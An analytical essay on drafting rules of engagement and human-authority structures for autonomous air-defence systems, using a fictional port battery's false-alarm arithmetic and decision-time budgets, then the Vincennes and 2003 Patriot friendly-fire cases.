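A jammer sends energy into a radar receiver to hide the real echo or surround it with false ones. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested methods that recognise targets from the pattern of their radar echo, and all of them got worse as the jamming grew stronger. The best still identified about 76% of targets in simulation when the noise and the jamming were each ten times as powerful as the echo. That figure measures accuracy in sorting objects into twelve classes, not the false alarm rate, so someone drafting rules of engagement could not use it to judge how often a jammed radar would wrongly identify a helicopter as hostile.

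False position data can cause a wrongful shot even when the system still recognises targets correctly. Suppose the battery takes its heading from satellite signals, and an enemy falsifies them so that the heading is off by two degrees. At three kilometres, every boundary stored in the system would be about 100 metres out of place, which could expose part of the passenger terminal that the no-fire sector is meant to protect.

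The system may keep reporting high confidence through all of this. Classifiers commonly convert their raw outputs into scores that add up to 1 across the classes they were trained to recognize. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but aren't guaranteed to match how often the classifier is right. If the only classes are drone, aircraft and bird, the scores for a kite must still add up to 1 across those three, and it may score highly as a drone. A system is calibrated when, for instance, its detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in changed conditions, calibration often fails when conditions change, and the errors can differ by class, object size or part of the image. Restoring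 calibration is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions, which a battery under attack won't have.

### The arithmetic of a day at the port

The fictional battery has a radar, a thermal camera and a rapid-fire gun on the quay. On a busy day it tracks 200 flying objects. Twenty are attack drones, and the other 180 are helicopters, light aircraft, large gulls, friendly drones, and police and hobbyist quadcopters. In tests, the system classified 95% of hostile objects and 2% of harmless ones as hostile. The numbers are invented for illustration.

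The share of "hostile" calls that are right equals the correct calls divided by all the calls:

| | Busy day | Quiet day | Busy day with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless tracks | 180 | 199 | 180 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct "hostile" calls | 19 | 0.95 | 16 |
| False "hostile" calls | 3.6 | 3.98 | 14.4 |
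| Share of "hostile" calls that are right | 84% | 19% | 53% |

The system performs equally well on the busy day and the quiet one, but on the quiet day there are far fewer drones to find, while harmless traffic produces about as many false alarms. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. A crew that learned to trust the display during a week of raids will be wrong four times out of five if it trusts the display as much during a lull.

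Jamming also reduces the share of "hostile" labels that are correct, but it does so by causing more errors. The battery misses four drones instead of one and makes four times as many false calls, so a "hostile" label is right only slightly more than half the time.

Even the busy day's 84% is poor if the gun fires without human approval. In automatic mode, each false call could lead to a shot, and 3.6 false calls a day is about 25 a week.

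A second sensor might help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Suppose the battery adds one with the same error rates and requires both to agree. With unrelated mistakes, they will both call the same harmless object hostile only 0.04% of the time, and on the quiet day the share of correct calls rises from 19% to about 92%. The detection rate falls slightly, to about 90%. But if the same objects fool both sensors, as the disguised boats did in Reifschneider's study, the false alarm rate stays at 2%. A rule that requires "two sensors" should therefore specify two that measure different things, and the engineers should report how often both were wrong about the same object.

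### What a clean test proves

The manufacturer might report that the system made no false calls in 300 trials with harmless objects. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with a true false alarm rate of about 1%. A system with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times) of getting through 300 independent trials without an error. With 180 harmless tracks a day, that rate would mean nearly two false calls every day.

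If a system makes no errors in a test, its highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The port can use this rule to work out how many trials it needs. For 95% of "hostile" calls on the quiet day to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 4,000, and showing that would take about 12,000 trials without a false alarm.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty radar readings from each of ten passing aircraft are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Mixing objects and conditions also leaves fewer trials for each combination. If the 300 trials were spread evenly over five kinds of object by day and by night, only 30 would involve light aircraft at night, and the error rate there could still be almost 10%.

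Hiring 12,000 aircraft for a test is impractical. Simulation can supply large numbers cheaply, but it may leave out whatever causes the errors. *ATRNet-STAR* notes that researchers usually simulate a partly hidden vehicle by blanking out part of the image, which does not resemble real radar images of vehicles behind trees or buildings. It may be better to collect the data at the port itself. With the gun disconnected, the battery could record about 180 harmless objects a day and reach 12,000 observations in about ten weeks. Many would be repeat visits by the same helicopters and gulls, so they would count for less than 12,000 independent trials, but they would be the helicopters and gulls that the battery would encounter in use.

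### Whether the rules should contain a number

There is a decent case for writing "engage only if the system's confidence exceeds 95%" into the ROE. Officers interpret "high confidence" differently, whereas a fixed number lets a government decide openly how much risk it accepts. It also prevents a tired unit from quietly lowering the setting, and investigators can check it afterwards.

Whoever set the number would misread it, because the chance that an object with a given score is hostile depends on how common hostile objects are. If the software was perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects were hostile, 95% of the test objects that scored 0.95 were hostile. At the port, where hostile objects are much rarer, an object with that score would be hostile about 68% of the time on the busy day and 9% of the time on the quiet one, even if every object looked exactly as it did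 in the tests. A software update could change these percentages again.

The law also requires things that a score does not measure. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, say that users need "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in an attack. This covers where the rounds will land and who is nearby, as well as what the target is. The ICRC holds that deciding whether something is a military objective takes judgements in context that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It also points out that, under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object normally used for civilian purposes is presumed to be civilian in case of doubt. A light aircraft with a score of 0.95 may have filed a flight plan, and calling the control tower would then resolve more doubt than a more precise score.

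On balance, the classifier's score should stay out of the ROE. A tactical directive can set a minimum score if it names the software version and states that reaching the minimum is not permission to fire: "In automatic mode the system must not fire at a track scoring below 0.9. A higher score does not by itself establish positive identification." Numerical limits on visibility, distance or time cause far fewer problems, because the crew can measure them without the classifier.

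A government that insists on a number in the ROE could set one for results, such as the number of harmless objects it will accept the battery firing at in a year, and let the staff work out the settings. That would be more honest, but few ministers are likely to approve a number above zero, and no test can prove that the battery will never fire at a harmless object.

### Writing the limits

Boulanin and colleagues divide the controls into limits on the weapon's use, control of its surroundings, and human supervision. The ICRC's proposed treaty limits cover target types, duration, area, scale and situation of use. For the port battery, the test findings lead to five limits, again with invented figures.

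The first limit to set is the area, because performance differs so much between water and buildings. "Automatic mode only in the seaward sector" restricts automatic fire to the side where the background is simple and stray rounds fall into the sea. On the landward side, the crew approves each shot. This deals with false alarms over the city but not with missed drones, so the battery also needs lookouts or another sensor there. Restrictions on firing generally address only false alarms, so reducing misses requires more ways of finding the target.

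A limit such as "no more than 20 minutes per activation" restricts how much can change after the commander has judged that automatic fire is lawful. Certain hours may also need their own rule. In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65% when drones were at nearly the same temperature as their background. At a port, temperatures may match this closely around sunrise and sunset. If local tests confirm this, the directive can forbid the crew during those hours to treat an empty thermal picture as evidence of an empty sky.

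The safest rule on target class permits automatic fire only at types that the engineers tested, and only if they also tested the harmless objects most easily confused with those types. A rule such as "Automatic fire only at the two types of attack drone listed in the annex" leaves the crew to decide on everything else, including new enemy drones. Some new drones will be harder to stop as a result, but a broader rule would let the software fire automatically at types it was never tested on.

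Traffic density is easy to overlook, but the number of false alarms depends on it. The 180 harmless tracks a day amount to 7.5 an hour, so at a 2% false alarm rate, automatic mode over the whole port would produce a false alarm roughly every seven hours. Suppose a fifth of the traffic crosses the seaward sector, and the crew switches on automatic mode there only when the sector contains no track known or thought to be harmless, and only for 20 minutes. An average of 0.5 harmless objects would then enter during each activation, and about one activation in 100 would lead to a shot at something harmless. The harbour master could lower this rate by holding back aircraft and ferries during a raid. Whether one in 100 is acceptable depends on whether the object is likely to be a gull or a light aircraft with a family on board, so the engineers need to report false alarms for birds and aircraft separately.

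The weather limit should match the range of conditions tested. If the engineers never tested the system in visibility below three kilometres, nobody knows whether it works well at two, and the directive should treat that uncertainty like a known failure. The directive should also specify how the crew measures visibility, for instance with the harbour's own instrument. Separate tests in rain and at night do not show how the system performs on a rainy night. A directive can rule out what Kwik's toolkit calls "dangerous combinations" with one sentence: "Automatic mode is permitted only in combinations of light and weather listed in the test annex."

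The enemy can exploit every one of these limits. If automatic mode is off in fog, a competent opponent will eventually notice and send drones in fog, when the crew can see least and has to approve every shot by hand. The commander should know this before signing the directive, and can prepare by assigning more crews on foggy nights or asking the engineers to test in fog next.

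## Assigning human authority for each decision

In fog, the port battery's crew has to approve every shot by hand. The effect on the port's safety depends on who approves the shot, what that person can see, and how many seconds are left. An order that requires only "human control" doesn't specify any of these.

### The decisions inside "human control"

The phrase covers at least six decisions, and different people can take them at different times:

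- Activating the system connects its weapons to its software, so that it can fire at all.
- Choosing the mode determines whether the software only recommends, waits for approval, or fires unless someone stops it.
- Declaring a track hostile settles what the object is.
- Permitting fire releases a weapon at it. The crew may have to hold fire on a hostile drone while it is above a crowded ferry.
- Stopping fire ends an engagement that has already begun.
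- Withdrawing the system takes it out of use until someone finds out what went wrong.

Public debate and the Pentagon's categories both mostly concern permission to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sorts weapons by whether the human is "in the loop" (selecting the targets), "on the loop" (watching the weapon and able to halt it) or "out of the loop".

Two batteries could share the label "human on the loop" and still be run very differently. At one, an officer checks the harbour and selects automatic mode for 20 minutes. At the other, a technician leaves automatic mode on overnight. The label fits both as long as someone is watching the screen.

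Whoever selects automatic mode in effect decides in advance that every object that later matches the target profile is hostile and may be fired on, because nobody makes those decisions for individual tracks or shots. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the judgement of lawfulness to a machine. If that is right, the person who selects the mode should be at least as senior as the person who approves a single shot.

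### An authority table for the port

An authority table shows which post may make each decision in each operating mode and degraded state. A degraded state is a declared condition in which a sensor, identification aid or link no longer performs as assumed in the rules. The battery needs separate rules for what triggers a degraded state.

Suppose the battery has since received small interceptor drones, which ram their targets, to use alongside its gun. A watch officer leads the crew on duty, and an identification officer sits at a separate console.

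| Decision | Normal state | Radar jammed or IFF unreliable | Link to headquarters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate the system | Battery commander, one watch at a time | Battery commander, after telling the force commander what has failed | Battery commander, under the last orders received |
| Choose the mode | Watch officer | Battery commander for automatic mode; watch officer for the others | Battery commander for automatic mode; watch officer for the others |
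| Declare a track hostile | Identification officer for drones; regional air-defence commander for crewed aircraft | Same posts, using at least one source that the fault does not affect | Identification officer for drones; battery commander for a crewed aircraft, and only if it is attacking |
| Permit fire | Watch officer for drones; battery commander for crewed aircraft | As normal, but a deputy shares the drones with the watch officer | As normal |
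| Stop fire | Any member of the crew | Any member of the crew | Any member of the crew |
| Withdraw the system | Battery commander | Battery commander or watch officer | Battery commander or watch officer |

If two degraded states apply at once, the crew follows the stricter entry. Each post also needs a named deputy, because commanders sleep.

The battery commander activates the system because someone must confirm at the start of each watch that the software version, the stored bearings and the orders agree, and be senior enough to refuse to activate it if they don't. If the link to headquarters fails, the last orders stay in force, because otherwise an enemy could disarm the battery by cutting a cable.

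The watch officer normally chooses the mode because they can see the traffic. When the system is degraded, for example by jamming, the battery commander must approve automatic mode. In the invented figures for the port, jamming makes the system four times as likely to fire at any given harmless object. The commander can decide once, before the drones arrive, so requiring their approval adds little delay. Automatic mode also stays off unless the test annex covers jamming of that strength.

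Different people identify the target and permit the shot. The identification officer works from the camera, IFF replies and flight plans, and does not control a weapon. The watch officer decides whether to permit the shot, considering what lies behind the target and whether the crew can wait. The regional air-defence commander decides whether to declare a crewed aircraft hostile, because a mistake could kill hundreds of people and the commander has a wider radar picture and a line to civil air traffic control.

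Under the table, when the sensors get worse, the people at the consoles keep the authority to permit firing, but a second person must also approve. A cautious drafter may also want to move that authority up the chain of command, but a call to headquarters could easily take longer than a drone's approach.

Anyone may stop fire, because the newest crew member might be the one who spots the rescue helicopter. But a mistaken stop could let an attacking drone destroy a port crane, or kill people if it was heading for a ferry, so the watch officer must be able to resume fire with a single word. The effect of a stop also depends on the weapon. The crew can call off an interceptor drone in flight if the radio link works, but they can't call back a burst from the gun.

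The system is easy to withdraw, but only the force commander may put it back into service. A crew under attack will want its gun back, and the force commander is better placed to consult the engineers first. The manufacturer does not appear in the table. It should report faults to the force commander but should not be able to switch the battery off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs American national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

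### How much time an approval gets

A table can list the watch officer as the person with authority to permit fire even when the officer has no time to use that authority. A time budget shows whether the officer has enough time to decide. The figures below are illustrative.

A drone flies towards the port at 50 metres per second, and the battery must intercept it at least 1 km out. The system needs 10 seconds to classify the drone, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it. Whatever remains is available for the decision:

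decision time = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ speed − classification time − interceptor flight time

| | Clear conditions | Jamming halves the detection range |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 6 km | 3 km |
| Distance to the intercept point | 5 km | 2 km |
| Flying time over that distance | 100 s | 40 s |
| Classification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor flight | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for the decision | 75 s | 15 s |
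| For each of five drones arriving together | 15 s | 3 s |

Halving the detection range removes four fifths of the decision time, because the classifier and the interceptor take as long as before. At a detection range of 2.25 km, there would be no decision time left. Jamming could well slow down the classification, which would leave less decision time than budgeted.

Suppose a proper check takes 15 seconds: three to read the track's speed and height, four to look at the camera picture, five to check IFF and flight plans, and three to see what lies behind the target. In clear conditions, an officer facing five drones can just manage it. Under jamming, the officer only has time to read the speed and height and press the button. In neither case is there time to call the harbour police about a quadcopter.

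So approval becomes approval in name only when it is most needed. When there is jamming on the port's busy day, the officer has a fifth of the time to check "hostile" labels, and the share of those labels that are wrong is about three times as high.

This suggests a simple rule for the directive. The battery times its crews' checks in rehearsal, and if a situation leaves less time per track than those checks take, the directive treats the mode as automatic, whatever its label on the console. All the limits on automatic fire then apply, including the seaward sector and the list of tested drone types. Without such a rule, a government could forbid automatic fire during jamming and still get something very close to it, with an officer nominally responsible for each shot.

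### Getting the time back

Making decisions earlier helps most. If a coastal radar outside the jamming picks up the raid at 12 km and passes on the tracks, the crew has 195 seconds, or 39 for each of the five drones. If the drones are flying in formation, the watch officer can also approve all five as a group in one 15-second decision. Group approval is sound only while the group stays the same, so it should list the tracks by number to exclude anything that enters the formation later, such as a light aircraft.

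A narrower zone reduces what the crew has to decide, although it does not by itself give them more time. If the harbour master has closed the seaward sector to aircraft and boats, the officer no longer needs to look up flight plans for it, although a pilot who missed the notice may still fly into it. Closing the sector costs the port money, and an enemy can force a closure by sending just one drone every few hours.

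Giving each operator fewer tracks allows more time per decision but requires more staff and equipment. With two approvers and five drones under jamming, one officer gets 5 seconds for each of three drones and the other gets 7.5 seconds for each of two. Restoring the full 15 seconds per drone would take five approvers. They would need five displays and a way to avoid sending two interceptors after the same drone, and they would all still rely on the same jammed radar picture.

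Automatic fire against set target classes removes the approval step. It is the only remedy that still works when no time is left for approval, for example when the gun must stop a drone that has slipped past the interceptors and is 20 seconds from the quay. But it relies on the classifier when jamming has made it less accurate.

Combining these options works better than using any one alone. Suppose three of the five drones come in over the closed seaward sector, where the gun may fire automatically at listed types while a crew member watches. The other two come in over the city, and two officers take one each. Each officer then has 15 seconds, enough for a full check even under jamming. These times depend on the direction the enemy chooses. If all five drones came in over the city, the officers would again have only 5 to 7.5 seconds per drone.

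Some raids will still leave an officer too little time to decide whether to fire. The force commander should say in advance what the crew should do in those cases, and one acceptable answer is to hold fire, sound the alarm and accept the loss of a crane. If the orders leave out this option, an officer with three seconds to decide will probably fire.

### What crews do with the time they have

Even 15 seconds helps only if the officer uses the time to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, against 97% for those without one. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when the other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted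 it. The students were not trained crews, and nothing was at stake.

Training seems to affect how much people rely on automation, though perhaps not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course could therefore leave a crew more trusting than before. Neither experiment reproduces an air-defence console, but Patriot crews' trust in automation in 2003 is a reason to take the problem seriously there.

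Quiet watches make the problem worse. The Australian researcher Kate Devitt cites findings that link boredom and lack of engagement to mind wandering and inattention. On quiet days, most of the port's "hostile" labels are also wrong, so that is when a bored crew most needs to be sceptical of them.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revised doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, but it also expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". These two passages are hard to reconcile, because the students did badly at monitoring a machine that is usually right.

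A battery can test whether its crew catches false labels by including harmless objects marked "hostile" in rehearsals and counting how many the approvers reject. If they approve nearly all of them, their approval adds little besides delay.

In the worst error by an American air-defence crew, by contrast, the system's data were correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system of its day. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked and that its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code.

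The crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending and picking up speed towards the ship. One operator also reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his IFF query pointed at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft shared with airliners, instead of moving it with the aircraft. The investigators attributed the misreadings to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious tendency to distort the data to fit an expected attack.

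The captain considered the decision before approving it. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, nearly three times what the port's crew gets for a single drone in clear conditions, but the reports he considered were wrong. More time and a senior officer would not have helped much unless someone had checked the aircraft's recorded height.

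Software that compared successive heights and displayed "climbing" might have saved the airliner. Vincennes is therefore evidence against relying on human approval alone, and some support for having machines do more of the identification. It doesn't show that Aegis should have fired by itself, because the lack of a friendly IFF response, the direction of flight and the gunfight on the surface might also have made the airliner match a target profile.

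The port's playbook applies this lesson by requiring two checks before anyone fires at a possible crewed aircraft. First, the identification officer reads out two heights taken ten seconds apart, giving the numbers rather than just saying "it's descending," and the watch officer repeats them. The battery commander then asks one person to give the best innocent explanation for the track. This takes perhaps 20 seconds, and there is time for it when radar picks up an aircraft at 40 km, but not when it picks up a small drone at 3 km.

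### Where to place the judgement

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

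That flexibility suits a battery whose available time can shrink from 75 seconds to 15. But whether something is "appropriate" can't be tested without a further standard, and the phrase leaves open who makes which decision. Other parts of the directive are easier to check. Operators must have training and procedures that explain what the system can and cannot do, and the interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Asking for input is a weak safeguard with three seconds left, which is a good reason to make breaking off the default.

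The directive also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve covered autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

The directive's current text dates from January 2023. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, but the new version had still not appeared at the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. Congress may also add rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some. An order that cites the directive should therefore give the date of the version.

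The ICRC wants fixed limits rather than a flexible standard. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the targets, time, place and situation of use, and require effective human supervision, including the ability to intervene in time and to deactivate the weapon.

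The port's automatic mode meets some of the ICRC's proposed limits, because the battery fires only at attack drones, for 20 minutes, in one sector. But the ICRC would also confine these weapons to places where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Only a closed sector comes close to meeting that limit, so automatic mode would require the harbour master's confirmation that the sector is closed. The ICRC also doubts that generalised target profiles suit objects that count as military only because of how someone uses them, such as a hobby quadcopter that an enemy has turned into a spotter. The battery already excludes small, slow quadcopters from automatic fire.

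These limits are much easier to verify than "appropriate" judgement. They are also expensive at a working port, and a government that expects raids every night may conclude it cannot clear the water each time. If so, it should say openly that it accepts the risk to anyone still there.

Human deliberation doesn't speed up when weapons do, so Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether commanders can deliberate beforehand and bind the machine to the result. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an advance control directive, a group of people with the authority to do so would similarly choose, with expert advice and no time pressure, which actions an autonomous system may take later.

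This differs from an ordinary set of pre-approved rules because the people who sign must know the system from simulations, exercises and trials. Devitt would slow down fast engagements in simulation so that the signers can work through each decision, and speed up slow missions, such as undersea surveillance, so that they can follow what happens. For swarms, she suggests running many simulated missions at high speed and showing the signers the range of outcomes. Rehearsal is meant to give them the knowledge and foresight that moral responsibility requires. On the account she uses, people are morally responsible only if they decided freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences.

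At the port, the force commander, the watch officers, a lawyer and an engineer could replay the jammed five-drone raid at a tenth of its speed. This would give them 30 seconds for each drone instead of three, long enough to argue about which tracks they would have approved. They would then write and sign a list of the cases in which they accept automatic fire.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients decide about their own bodies, while the ferry passengers have not agreed to the directive. An enemy would also study the directive and adapt to it, unlike a disease. The signers can foresee only what the simulation contains, which may not include the failure that matters. Devitt presents the idea as a method and leaves the specific prohibitions and operational limits to each deployment. The method works best inside limits like the ICRC's, because a group of officers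 can think through a 20-minute drone operation over closed water far more thoroughly than a month-long one in mixed traffic.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They must decide by consensus. By September 2026 the convention's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

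On 4 September, the last day of the session, American and Russian diplomats had several requirements removed from the text, according to Washington Post sources cited by RTVI. One would have obliged a person to check targets selected by AI before a strike. Others called for systems to work predictably and reliably. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

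In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations urged the convention's review conference, which meets only every five years, to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according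 to the Guardian, as reported in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

A two-year mandate runs to late 2028, and a treaty would then need ratification. Until then, the existing law of armed conflict applies, and more specific limits have to come from national policy and orders like the port's. A drafter might watch for the return of the deleted requirement that a person check each target. If a binding text restores it, the battery could lose its automatic mode unless selecting that mode in advance, for two listed types of drone over closed water, is accepted as a check.

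## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. Investigators found that the crew in the first shootdown had followed its rules of engagement.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Army sent its batteries to the war to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets like the Scud. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they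 could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado

The main public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was shot down at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, when it was still 22 March in Britain, which is why sources differ on the date.

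The aircraft's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) worked when the ground crew checked it before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, and the board ruled out that he had turned the IFF off. The crew could not use the procedure for flying home with a failed IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

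As the pilot began his descent towards the base, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The battery queried the track and got no reply. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered this a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

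The crew then had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter decision time, less than ten seconds, but only in passing. The British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable. The difference matters because a minute allows time for another check.

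The crew had little information to check against because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

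The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from other units, whether or not a person approved each shot. The word is easily misread as meaning that the battery fired without human approval. After the war, the Army's Center for Lessons Learned urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) presents this as advice against automatic mode, but it may have been a warning about isolated batteries. Because of this ambiguity, an order that uses the word should define it.

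### How both inquiries can be right

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in accordance with procedures and ROE. It blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that nobody was charged or disciplined.

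The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the ROE, but found the ROE "not robust enough" to keep a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. It also found the classification criteria far too broad, because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament in one short statement that the battery had followed its ROE and that the ROE were inadequate.

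These findings are compatible because Central Command's concerns whether the crew did what the rule allowed, while the British criticism concerns whether the rule was safe to follow with Patriot. In effect, the ROE let the crew fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. That would be sensible if Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" label were nearly always right, but the stored criteria were loose enough to cover a Tornado coming in to land.

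The IFF query added less protection than it seemed to, because the Patriot system already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A crew that queried a track labeled hostile and got no reply could think it had confirmed the label, when it had only rechecked part of the evidence behind it.

Narrower criteria also carry a risk. If Iraq had secretly bought an unfamiliar missile, the missile could have destroyed the radar and left nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles. However, The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war.

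### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported at the time in *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site. According to Government Executive, the Patriot crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy aircraft.

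Pilots were already nervous about Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several aircrews had manoeuvred hard and called radar planes for help after a Patriot locked on to them.

If the crew was absent, as reported, nobody was at the console to break the lock. A limit on automatic mode should therefore cover locking on as well as firing.

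### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before units fired any more missiles. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), their solution was to keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns.

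On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre. The centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the same track and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". But all three relied on Patriot equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

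The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire without another command. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Post reports that Central Command, in its summary, said only that the centre ordered two missiles launched.

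The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command found that the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. In Hawley's version, there was no missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. Near the end of the interceptor's flight, its seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

This will be hard to settle because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion, had seen false missile tracks appear on its screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

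According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but nobody had warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs saw no change to the ROE in response to the false tracks.

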